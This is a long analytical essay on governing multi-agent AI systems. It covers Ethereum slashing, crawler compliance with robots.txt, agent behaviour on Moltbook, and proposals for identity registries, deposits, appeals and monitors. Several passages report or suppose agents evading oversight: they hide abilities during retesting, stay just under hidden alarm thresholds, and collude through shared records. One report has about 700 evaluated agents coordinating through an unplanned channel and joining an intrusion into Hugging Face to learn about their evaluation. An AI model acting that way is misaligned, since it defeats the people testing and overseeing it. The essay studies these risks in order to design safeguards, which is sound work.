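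The most serious offence is self-contradiction. A validator may not propose two different blocks for the same place in the ledger or cast certain pairs of conflicting votes, because enough contradictory votes could make two versions of the ledger look final. Every message carries a digital signature that only the holder of the validator's key can produce, so two contradictory messages prove the offence to anyone who sees both. An accuser cannot invent this evidence, so false reports like those agents filed in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations would achieve nothing here.

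The penalty is called slashing. As Benjamin Edgington explains in eth2book's *Part 2*, an online guide to the network, it removes the validator and has three parts. The validator loses a fraction of its stake at once. This used to be 1/32, but an upgrade in 2025 made it much smaller. Its owner then has to wait about 36 days to withdraw the rest, and the validator keeps losing small amounts as if it were failing to do its work. Halfway through the wait comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others committed an offence at about the same time:

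penalty = the smaller of B and 3SB/T

Here B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after it, and T is all the ether staked. The table applies the formula to a validator with 32 ETH, using the total for April 2026.

| Stake slashed within the 36 days | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|
| One validator with 32 ETH | Less than 0.0001 ETH |
| 77 such validators | 0.006 ETH |
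| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more | All 32 ETH |

Ethereum raises penalties when many validators offend together, whereas the communities Ostrom studied raised them for repeat offenders. The reasoning is that an isolated offence is probably an accident, while hundreds of thousands at once may be an attack. The formula also doesn't require information about who owns which validators. An owner with 10 percent of the stake gains nothing by spreading it over thousands of validators, because if they all sign contradictory messages, each loses 30 percent of its stake. But a bug in widely used software could produce the same pattern as an attack, and honest owners would then pay the heaviest penalty.

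### Who has been penalized

Rated, a site that tracks validators, lists 573 validators slashed in 151 incidents. Its data run to at least March 2026. The largest incident involved 77 validators.

| Size of operator | Slashed in the past year | Slashed since the start |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 validators | 1 | 243 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 6 | 20 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 to 100 | 9 | 23 |
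| Solo stakers | 26 | 227 |

Two companies, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, account for 207 of the 243 in the top row. Large operators may have become more careful since then, but these counts are not rates and do not show which group is more likely to offend.

Edgington writes that, as far as anyone can tell, every offence but one was an accident in which an owner ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to guard against a breakdown. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. The same kind of mistake caused a large incident in September 2025. Unlock BC's *Ethereum Hit by Rare Mass Slashing, 39 Validators Penalized* traces it to routine maintenance at one company and a migration at another, which accidentally created duplicate validators. Each penalized validator lost about 0.3 ETH, then worth around $1,300.

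The monitor detects contradictory messages almost perfectly, but nearly everyone it has caught was trying to comply. Edgington thinks the immediate deduction is unduly harsh on small owners and would abolish it. We cannot tell from the low number of attacks how well the penalties deter attackers. Owners may fear losing their stake, or few may have anything to gain from an attack. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare a similar network without the penalties.

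Only one watcher needs to notice an offence and pass on the proof. The network's code includes a reward for the watcher, but it is switched off because whoever writes the next block could copy the report and claim the money. The block's writer therefore gets the whole reward, and the network depends on volunteers to search for offences. Edgington considers this less than ideal but finds that the volunteers report offences quickly. Rated credits Coinbase with the most reports, 57, probably more because it runs over 63,000 validators, and so often gets to write a block, than because it is especially vigilant.

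### What large stakers can do

Some harmful behaviour leaves no proof. Ethereum divides time into slots, with one validator to write the block in each, and groups every 32 slots into an epoch. It assigns later slots at random, using numbers that the block writers contribute. A validator with the last slot in an epoch can compute the assignments with and without its own number, and can skip its block if its owner would get better slots without that number. The owner loses the reward for that block, but skipping a block is not a slashable offence and looks just like a breakdown.

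A large owner has more opportunities to do this. An owner with 10 percent of the stake holds the last two slots in about one epoch in 100 and can then choose among four results. An owner with 1 percent gets that chance in one epoch in 10,000.

*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) calculates the penalty for skipped blocks that would remove the gain from manipulation. For owners with between 5 and 10 percent of the stake, the necessary penalty rises with their share, because larger owners gain more from each manipulation. In the deterrence condition, g is larger for the stronger party. A flat penalty would also penalize solo stakers, who accidentally miss 1 to 2 percent of their slots. The paper therefore proposes a light penalty for isolated misses early in an epoch and a heavier one for misses that cluster near the end. This would target the misses most likely to be deliberate,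 but an outside observer still could not tell whether any particular late miss was deliberate.

### A rule for crawlers without a monitor

Web crawlers are programs that visit websites and copy their pages, for search engines and increasingly for AI companies. Since 1994, site owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit, which pages they may copy, and how long they should wait between visits. The file is not legally binding and includes no way to monitor crawlers or penalize violations.

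In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues measured how far crawlers complied with robots.txt (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). They logged about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their university, from 130 crawlers that identified themselves and many that did not. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each.

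Crawlers complied less as the rules in sites' robots.txt files became stricter. Crawlers that collect data on how sites rank in searches complied most, and search engines' crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and crawlers that gather training data came in between. Crawlers for AI search engines rarely even fetched the file, so any compliance was largely coincidental.

Those results are grouped by category of crawler, and one company can dominate a category. Apple's crawler, classed as an AI search crawler, made over 15 percent of all visits. The three versions also ran one after another, so a crawler that changed its behavior in March for some other reason would appear to be reacting to the new rules. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier, much smaller test of seven AI crawlers. Six respected robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, from ByteDance,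 which had made no such promise, ignored it.

Crawlers can also use another crawler's name, so that the wrong crawler is blamed for a violation. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the violations recorded under the names of usually compliant crawlers to such impostors. Crawlers that identified themselves made only 42 percent of the visits in the data. The rest came from people and from an unknown number of crawlers that gave no recognizable name, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate for crawlers as a whole.

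### Blocking and charging

Sites used to have a reason to welcome crawlers because search engines sent them readers, but that exchange has weakened. A Pew Research Center study described in *terms.txt* (2026) followed the searches of 900 Americans in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 percent when it did not. Sites had already begun to object. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in major training collections.

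In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a line Cloudflare has also introduced for robots.txt, which lets a site state separate preferences for search, AI training and AI answers. Unlike blocking, which denies crawlers access, this line relies on them to comply.

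Blocking works only on crawlers that the network can recognize. Blocking by declared name penalizes companies that label their crawlers honestly and gives the rest a reason to disguise theirs as ordinary browsers. Blocking by network address is harder to evade, but Kim and colleagues note that crawlers can switch addresses easily. There is little good evidence on how crawlers have responded. A fall in visits from declared AI crawlers could mean either that they stopped coming or that they started hiding.

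A site's ability to charge crawlers depends on bargaining power as well as recognition. A famous newspaper may be able to sell access, but a small site that blocks a crawler can disappear from the searches that bring its readers. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare's description of this choice between allowing AI training and losing visibility. Like the downstream farmers after the donor built the headworks, the small site has little leverage, because the AI company loses almost nothing if the site withdraws. A network operator that blocks crawlers for millions of sites can threaten a much larger loss, as the merchants' guild did, but the sites then depend on a company with its own interests.

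### Moltbook: plenty of upvotes, few downvotes

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and Meta agreed to buy it that March. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Much as on human sites, a few posts attracted most of the attention, but this pattern can arise without shared norms.

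The largest study of whether agents corrected one another found almost no sign that they did. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. The posts received 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes. Downvotes were therefore 0.6 percent of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10 to 20 percent of votes on Reddit. The comments received 1,084 downvotes in total. The ten accounts that produced the most material a classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

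The agents' reluctance to downvote on Moltbook resembles behavior in SanctSim, where several models gave rewards freely and rarely punished. Agents in that game had to spend tokens to punish, but downvoting on Moltbook is free, so expense cannot explain the reluctance there. The agents' instructions may explain part of it. Most agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at intervals to download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it step by step. For most of the study, the checklist did not include voting. In March the site added an instruction to upvote anything an agent enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

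An earlier study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), reported more favourable results. Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and classified 18.4 percent of the posts as containing instructions. Those posts were more likely than others to draw replies that warned of danger or rule-breaking. However, the method relied on keywords, so a post could count as an instruction because it contained "use" or "run", and a reply could count as enforcement because it contained "risky", even if it only discussed risk. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether agents changed their behaviour after a warning. Warnings may have been more common than downvotes, but nobody has shown that they worked as sanctions.

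Agents can develop shared conventions without a designer. Törnberg notes that agents did so in OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026, where they also formed an unplanned channel of coordination.

### The platform as moderator

Most of the moderation that researchers have documented on Moltbook came from its operators. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments in the site's first two weeks, and that their share fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened. The operators also limited new agents' activity, restricted cryptocurrency advertisements and made agents solve puzzles before their posts appeared. Schlicht set up the site alongside his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, and these studies do not establish which decisions came from a person and which from a program.

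Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the site's instruction files. They concluded that hard constraints worked and soft guidance did not. In the clearest case, new agents' average activity fell from 33 actions to 4 after the site limited them to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. Even this limit may not have been fully enforced, because new agents still averaged 3.6 posts.

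The effects of other changes are harder to determine. After the site told agents not to advertise cryptocurrency in its main forum, such posts there fell by 83 percent, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But their share of the forum fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. All other posts therefore fell by about 79 percent, so the rule probably had little effect. When the puzzles arrived in late February, the site also relaxed its advice on following other agents. Posts more than doubled and the share flagged as spam rose from 8 to 16 percent, but because the two changes coincided and there was no comparison group, it is unclear which was responsible.

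The distinction between hard and soft rules is also unclear. Posts per day halved after a new checklist advised agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Where the advice appeared may have mattered more than whether it was binding, because agents read the checklist on every visit but could ignore a reference file. The redesign that introduced the checklist also changed several other instructions, and the data covered only the four days after it.

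### Who is behind an agent?

Moltbook is weak evidence about what agents do when left alone if people wrote many of the posts. Owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits, so a harmful post may reflect what the owner wanted, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out. Some people also got past the site's checks and ran spam campaigns directly.

Li tried to distinguish autonomous from human-influenced activity by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner often intervenes should post irregularly. Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that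 had made the news, including a religion and claims of consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, which provided a partial check because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7 percent of the authors in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This suggests that their owners were paying closer attention, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

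Automation can also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents acted irregularly, in bursts often less than a second apart, and took this as a sign of automated scripts. Their measure included comments, which Li left out, but the disagreement shows that timing alone establishes little. A person can also schedule posts at perfectly regular intervals. Li's other clue, promotional or task-like wording, had no detectable relationship with timing, so it could not confirm the classification.

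The number of owners is uncertain. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have in its first days. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found 106,916 linked accounts on X, all but eight of them tied to one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can hold many X accounts, just as one owner in Friedman and Resnick's model can return under many names. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days, concludes that nobody can tell from the data whether a given account is autonomous, directed by a person or a person.

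Researchers could test the timing method on agents whose owners agree to log every instruction they send, and measure how often it mistakes scripts for people and people for scripts. Without such a test, or some way of tying each agent to an accountable owner, a platform that suspends an account cannot know whether an agent or a person was running it, or whether the same owner has many others.

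## Proposals for agent institutions and what they assume

Most designs for agent institutions start from a problem that Moltbook has: a penalty on an account may never affect whoever is responsible for the account. They propose registries, logs, deposits and appeals. Researchers have published these designs faster than anyone has tested them.

### Five proposals

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out the general design behind their market experiment in a companion paper led by Federico Pierucci. Designers write a governance graph and publish it before any agent joins. The smallest graph, with only two standings (active and suspended), is easy to understand but punishes a minor pricing slip as severely as a cartel. Cautious agents may therefore avoid legitimate competition while bold ones accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. Adding warnings and fines allows finer distinctions,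 but a graph with four standings needs at least 18 settings, compared with about three for the smallest.

The framework relies entirely on formal penalties because AI agents may lack the moral commitments and concern for reputation that lead people to follow rules when nobody is watching. Pierucci and his co-authors argue that a penalty larger than the gain from cheating makes compliance an agent's best choice, whatever it privately wants. That is true only if the monitor is perfect. With the imperfect monitor in the earlier examples, a sanction of 67 was needed to deter a gain of 10. The agent must also care about what the penalty takes away. A fine will not deter an agent that is indifferent to money, though a suspension would still stop it.

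They also argue that a graph is easier to verify than the agents it governs. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs whose interactions could go wrong, while the graph needs checking only once. But whether its penalties exceed the gains from cheating depends on the agents, and a new agent may find a profitable violation that nobody anticipated.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of specialized agents. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, would confine these agents to a market with controlled links to the outside world. They propose four layers of protection: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would pay for the harm they do to shared resources. For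 example, an agent would pay a high fee to add text to a shared database if 95 percent of the text repeated existing entries, because clutter makes searches less accurate and more expensive. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on such markets, suggests that high-risk sectors might first test their agents in a completely sealed market.

Törnberg derives seven principles from social science. Agents that benefit from a shared good should contribute to it. Authority should be accountable and open to challenge. Institutions should separate conflicting functions, keep judgements independent, reward criticism and correction, let people set overall purposes, and revise their rules based on results. He applies the principles to scientific publishing, where an agent's operator would earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit new ones. Superficial reviews could also earn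 credits, so other reviewers would check the reviews.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts controls by who can apply them. One organization may run all the agents, several organizations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organization can limit its own agents' permissions in all three settings, but on the open internet it cannot make a stranger's agent keep a log. The paper identifies such gaps but does not recommend policies.

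In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It has five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating how they interact, monitoring them, reporting incidents, and encouraging good conduct through liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

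| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who sees the evidence | What a violator can lose | How it can contest a penalty | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance graph | The institution's designers, in a public file | A monitoring program, regulators and auditors | Income, permissions, its place in the system | A log for use in disputes, but no set procedure | One version, in a simulated market |
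| DeepMind's agent market | Market designers, standards bodies and regulators | Vetted overseers and monitoring programs | Its deposit, credentials and access | Overseers can restart an agent stopped by mistake | Nothing as a whole system |
| Törnberg's principles | People set purposes and limits; rules change with results | Anyone, through a public record of decisions | Credits and editorial authority | Independent appeals | Five principles operate in one journal, without a comparison |
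| Australian report | One organization, the participants, a platform or nobody | Each organization sees its own logs and any shared log | Access, or a deal that others cancel | Arbitrators named in advance, where there is a shared agreement | Not as a set, though some payment networks already identify agents |
| Foundation's memo | Developers, users, evaluators and regulators together | Users of registries and incident reports | Contracts, insurance cover or damages | Not one of the five areas | Nothing as a whole |

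The journal in the third row is MoltJournal, which Törnberg designed and runs. He presents it as an illustration of the principles.

### Appeals

The governance graph lets a penalized agent regain its standing by behaving well afterward, but this is different from an appeal, because an agent that set off a false alarm still has to serve the penalty. In Tomašev and colleagues' market, an independent AI overseer would judge whether an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, and a program would then transfer the agent's deposit to an insurance pool or the injured party. Tomašev and colleagues do not describe how the agent's owner could contest the judgement before the transfer.

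Suppose appeals clear half of the penalized honest agents and none of the guilty ones. That cuts q from 0.05 to 0.025. The smallest effective sanction falls from 67 to 57, and an honest agent's average loss falls from 3.3 to 1.4 per round. If appeals also clear half of the guilty agents, the sanction has to double from its original 67, and honest agents lose as much as they did without appeals. Appeals therefore help only if they use evidence the first decision lacked or a better judge.

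Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether sanctions are legitimate, proportionate and reversible, as well as whether they increase cooperation. None of the five proposals includes a test of appeals among language-model agents.

### Lasting identity

Because owners can copy and replace agents, Törnberg would hold a lasting human or organizational operator responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose a central directory that gives each agent an unforgeable identifier and links it to its owner's verified legal identity. The link would extend to any agents the agent creates.

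This works only for agents that need to enter the market. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet there may be nobody with the standing to issue identities to everyone. A commercial platform can register its own agents but has no incentive to register other people's, and an agent on somebody's home computer may have no issuer. Legal owners can also be as easy to replace as names, if an owner can form a new company and leave the old one with no assets.

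Reliably linking an agent to its owner also threatens privacy. Someone who could read both the directory and the log might work out a firm's suppliers, prices and plans from what its agents do. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonyms could hide an owner's name while preventing the owner from starting again under a new pseudonym.

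Neither method limits the power of whoever runs the registry. If A's owner ran the computing pool's registry, that owner could remove D and take D's share without breaking any rule about draws. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture central infrastructure and use it as a weapon. They call for accountable governors but do not say how to keep them accountable.

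Part of the technology is already in use. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets merchants and banks recognize when an agent is making a purchase for a cardholder. The service shows that identifying agents is practical where a company has already verified its customers, but it is not evidence on whether identified agents behave better.

### Reliable records

Tomašev and colleagues want an append-only ledger in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. When several organizations are involved, Reid and colleagues propose that each sign the record of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can combine the records.

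Both methods can expose later tampering, but neither can show that an entry was true when it was written. B's owner could sign a log that leaves out B's extra draws. The scheduler's log would be better evidence, unless B's owner controlled the scheduler.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents share a memory. An automatic memory file had kept three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. The operator now has to approve an entry before it becomes shared knowledge, and corrections supersede errors without erasing them, so later readers can see what went wrong. This makes the operator a bottleneck, and the operator's biases can shape what every agent treats as known. Another fabrication occurred after the new rules took effect. The study covers one system, with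 12 event records and no comparison group, so it cannot show that approval reduced errors.

A public record can also help agents coordinate against the people it should protect, as open records have helped firms collude. Restricting access reduces that risk but gives the people who can read the record an advantage over everyone else.

### Something to lose

Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring a deposit before an agent takes on high-stakes work. The deposit gives the agent's owner something to lose, and Ethereum uses deposits for the same purpose.

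The strong agent in the earlier example could lose only 30 through exclusion, less than the necessary sanction of 67. If the pool also holds a deposit of 40 and keeps it for a while after the agent leaves, the agent can lose 70, which is enough. But the deposit doesn't make the penalties more accurate. With the original monitor, even an honest agent would lose about 3.3 a round to false alarms, or about 30 over all later rounds if δ is 0.9. That is everything the strong agent gains from membership, so it would have no reason to join.

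Deposits are also hardest on owners with little money. D's owner may be unable to set aside 40 even though D would never break a rule. Insurance could cover such owners, and insurers could charge careless owners more. However, an insured owner loses less when its agent does harm, and an insurer that can refuse cover gains power over who may take part. Paying forfeited deposits into an insurance pool rather than to the accuser also removes a motive for false accusations.

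### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Suppose three monitors each wrongly accuse an honest agent in 10 percent of cases, and a penalty requires two votes. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful penalty is 2.8 percent. If the monitors are copies of one model and always make the same errors, the chance stays at 10 percent, and their unanimous vote looks more convincing than it should.

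Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record each reviewer's judgement before showing it the others'. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which one persuasive adversary lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which suggests that even different monitors can lose their independence once they communicate.

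Using a variety of models as monitors can mean replacing a good one with a worse one. It may also achieve less than it appears to, because models from different companies can learn the same errors from similar training data. Operators have to disclose which model they use, and someone has to check what they say. Researchers could test the remedy by giving the same cases, with known answers, to panels of different models and panels of copies of one model, then measuring how often the members of each panel are wrong together.

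### Decisions faster than people can review

Agents could use up a computing pool long before a human judge had read the complaint, whereas farmers in Valencia can wait until Thursday for the water court. Several proposals therefore use circuit breakers, which are programs that slow or stop activity when a measurement crosses a threshold.

Waiting periods give people time to step in. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Another check before the deal would have prevented this, and a waiting period would have let the buyer cancel. But delays reduce the benefit of automation, and agents could send reviewers more requests than they can read or learn to manipulate the reviewers. A circuit breaker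 that pauses the whole pool also penalizes agents that complied, as the cartel's price wars did.

The proposals differ on whether agents should know what triggers an intervention. The governance graph is fully public, while Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues want some triggers hidden. If agents know that an alarm goes off at 100 transactions a minute, they can stay at 99 to avoid it. But hidden triggers make it hard for an owner to contest an alarm, and they prevent outsiders from checking whether the operator treats everyone alike. An institution could publish its rules and penalties, keep the alarm thresholds secret, and show them to an independent reviewer during an appeal.

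### A new model under the same name

An owner can replace the model behind an agent and keep the agent's name, deposit and reputation. Törnberg would record which model made each contribution, and Tomašev and colleagues would retest agents periodically. The institution must still decide whether an agent keeps its reputation after an update. If every update resets it, owners may put off useful updates so that their agents aren't treated as newcomers again. If it carries over, a new model receives trust that the old one earned.

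Retesting can show that an agent has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the ability is absent if the agent would have reason to hide it. Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some tests that nobody is monitoring it, then comparing its behaviour with how it behaves in other tests. They also warn that results go out of date as the surrounding agents change.

Agents may also interfere with the tests. According to Törnberg, the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's 2026 evaluations exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through their unplanned channel. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation. The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on how well the agents are separated from the people who test them.

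### Are good rules enough for selfish agents?

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a desired result. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that such rules have a limit and that agents must also be prosocial, meaning they give weight to others' welfare.

Suppose two companies' agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but its terms cannot depend on whether an agent worked hard or did the minimum. Both companies would be better off if both agents worked hard, yet each agent gains by saving effort. Fines and bonuses cannot correct this because they would be the same for either level of effort.

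In the general version, a contract has to apply one rule to all the situations it cannot tell apart. Huang and colleagues assume that in some of those situations, selfish agents cannot sustain any of the outcomes that are best for the group. The expected loss is then greater than zero:

Δ(M) = E[W* − W(M)] > 0

Here M is the set of rules, W* is the highest total payoff possible, and W(M) is the highest total payoff that selfish agents can sustain under those rules. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption. It is still unclear how often real agents face situations that fit the assumption. Huang and colleagues accept that the result does not apply when a contract can cover everything relevant, or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* limits the claim to "common" mechanisms, while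 the May version used the word "realistic".

Private information imposes another limit. If A wants to sell D some capacity and each alone knows what the capacity is worth to it, no rules can guarantee that the trade is efficient, needs no outside money and leaves both sides willing to take part. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) explains this result, which is a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite.

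A prosocial agent in Huang and colleagues' model maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. Suppose overdrawing raises an agent's payoff by 5 but lowers the others' combined payoff by 10, so the group loses 5. A selfish agent takes the extra units, while an agent with λ above 1 leaves them, even if nobody is watching.

The researchers tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4, in 27,000 one-shot games. The table below shows the average efficiency score, out of 100, for one version, a prisoner's dilemma. Agents chose whether to cooperate or defect, and also chose a level of effort that the contract could not detect. Some were told to maximize their own payoff, some were told to maximize the group's total, and some were given neither instruction.

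| Contract | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Written but not enforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced by a program | 39 | 87 | 100 |

Under an enforced contract, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents was about 60 points. Without the hidden choice of effort, the gap fell to 16 points, which could be due to chance. Contracts were therefore nearly enough when they could cover everything that mattered.

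The middle column complicates the case for prosocial instructions. Huang and colleagues estimated from games without contracts that λ was close to zero in four of the five models. Yet agents with neither instruction did nearly as well as prosocial ones once they had agreed on a contract, even an unenforced one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes measuring agents' properties as targets for design and regulation. Huang and colleagues' results suggest measuring these properties under several sets of rules, because an agent that looks selfish under one may cooperate under another.

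Huang and colleagues also ran 900 fishery games. Groups with five prosocial agents lasted about four months longer than groups with none, while enforced contracts did not increase the total gain. The theorem does not explain why contracts did not increase the gain in games where the fish grew back at a fixed rate, because agents in those games could have written a perfect rule. They set catch limits too low and renegotiated in only 12 percent of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient. A competent human designer might have written better contracts.

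In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde starts instead from selfish agents, because an open platform cannot ensure that every owner tells its agent to be prosocial, and such instructions may not last if owners favour the agents that earn most. Tewolde and his co-authors built CoopEval, in which six models made more than 50,000 decisions under different arrangements. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), agents scored 0.07 with no arrangement, 0.59 when they met the same partner repeatedly, 0.70 when they could hand the decision to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts with payments that depended on their actions. In a simulation where models became more common as they earned more, scores rose to at least 0.99 under each of the three arrangements and fell to 0.02 without any.

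Showing agents their partners' past behaviour raised the score only to 0.32, and a longer history lowered it to 0.23. Agents may have found the records hard to interpret. Ng and Shen cite RepuNet, a system in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut ties with defectors. Records may therefore work better when agents have an obvious way to respond to them.

CoopEval is consistent with the theorem because every action that affected payoffs was visible to its contracts. Together, the two studies suggest that selfish agents can do well under good rules when monitoring covers everything important, and that prosocial agents help most when it leaves gaps. Tewolde points out, however, that the same rules could help agents collude against outsiders. Huang and colleagues instructed their prosocial agents to maximize the same total that the study measured, so the agents' success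 mainly shows that models follow such instructions.

A single selfish member can also exploit a prosocial group and cause a collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together. Someone would then have to verify that each agent is running the code it shows, and repeat the check after each update, which raises the problems of identity and retesting again.

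Institutions might also shape dispositions. Pierucci and his co-authors propose training models on records of agents that behaved well under effective rules, though they have not tested this. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) gives a reason to try something like this, arguing that AI developed to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to cooperate. Researchers could give one group of agents this training, leave another group without it, and add a few selfish agents to both. If effort stayed hidden and an expert wrote the contract, the comparison would show whether the trained disposition persists when other agents exploit it.
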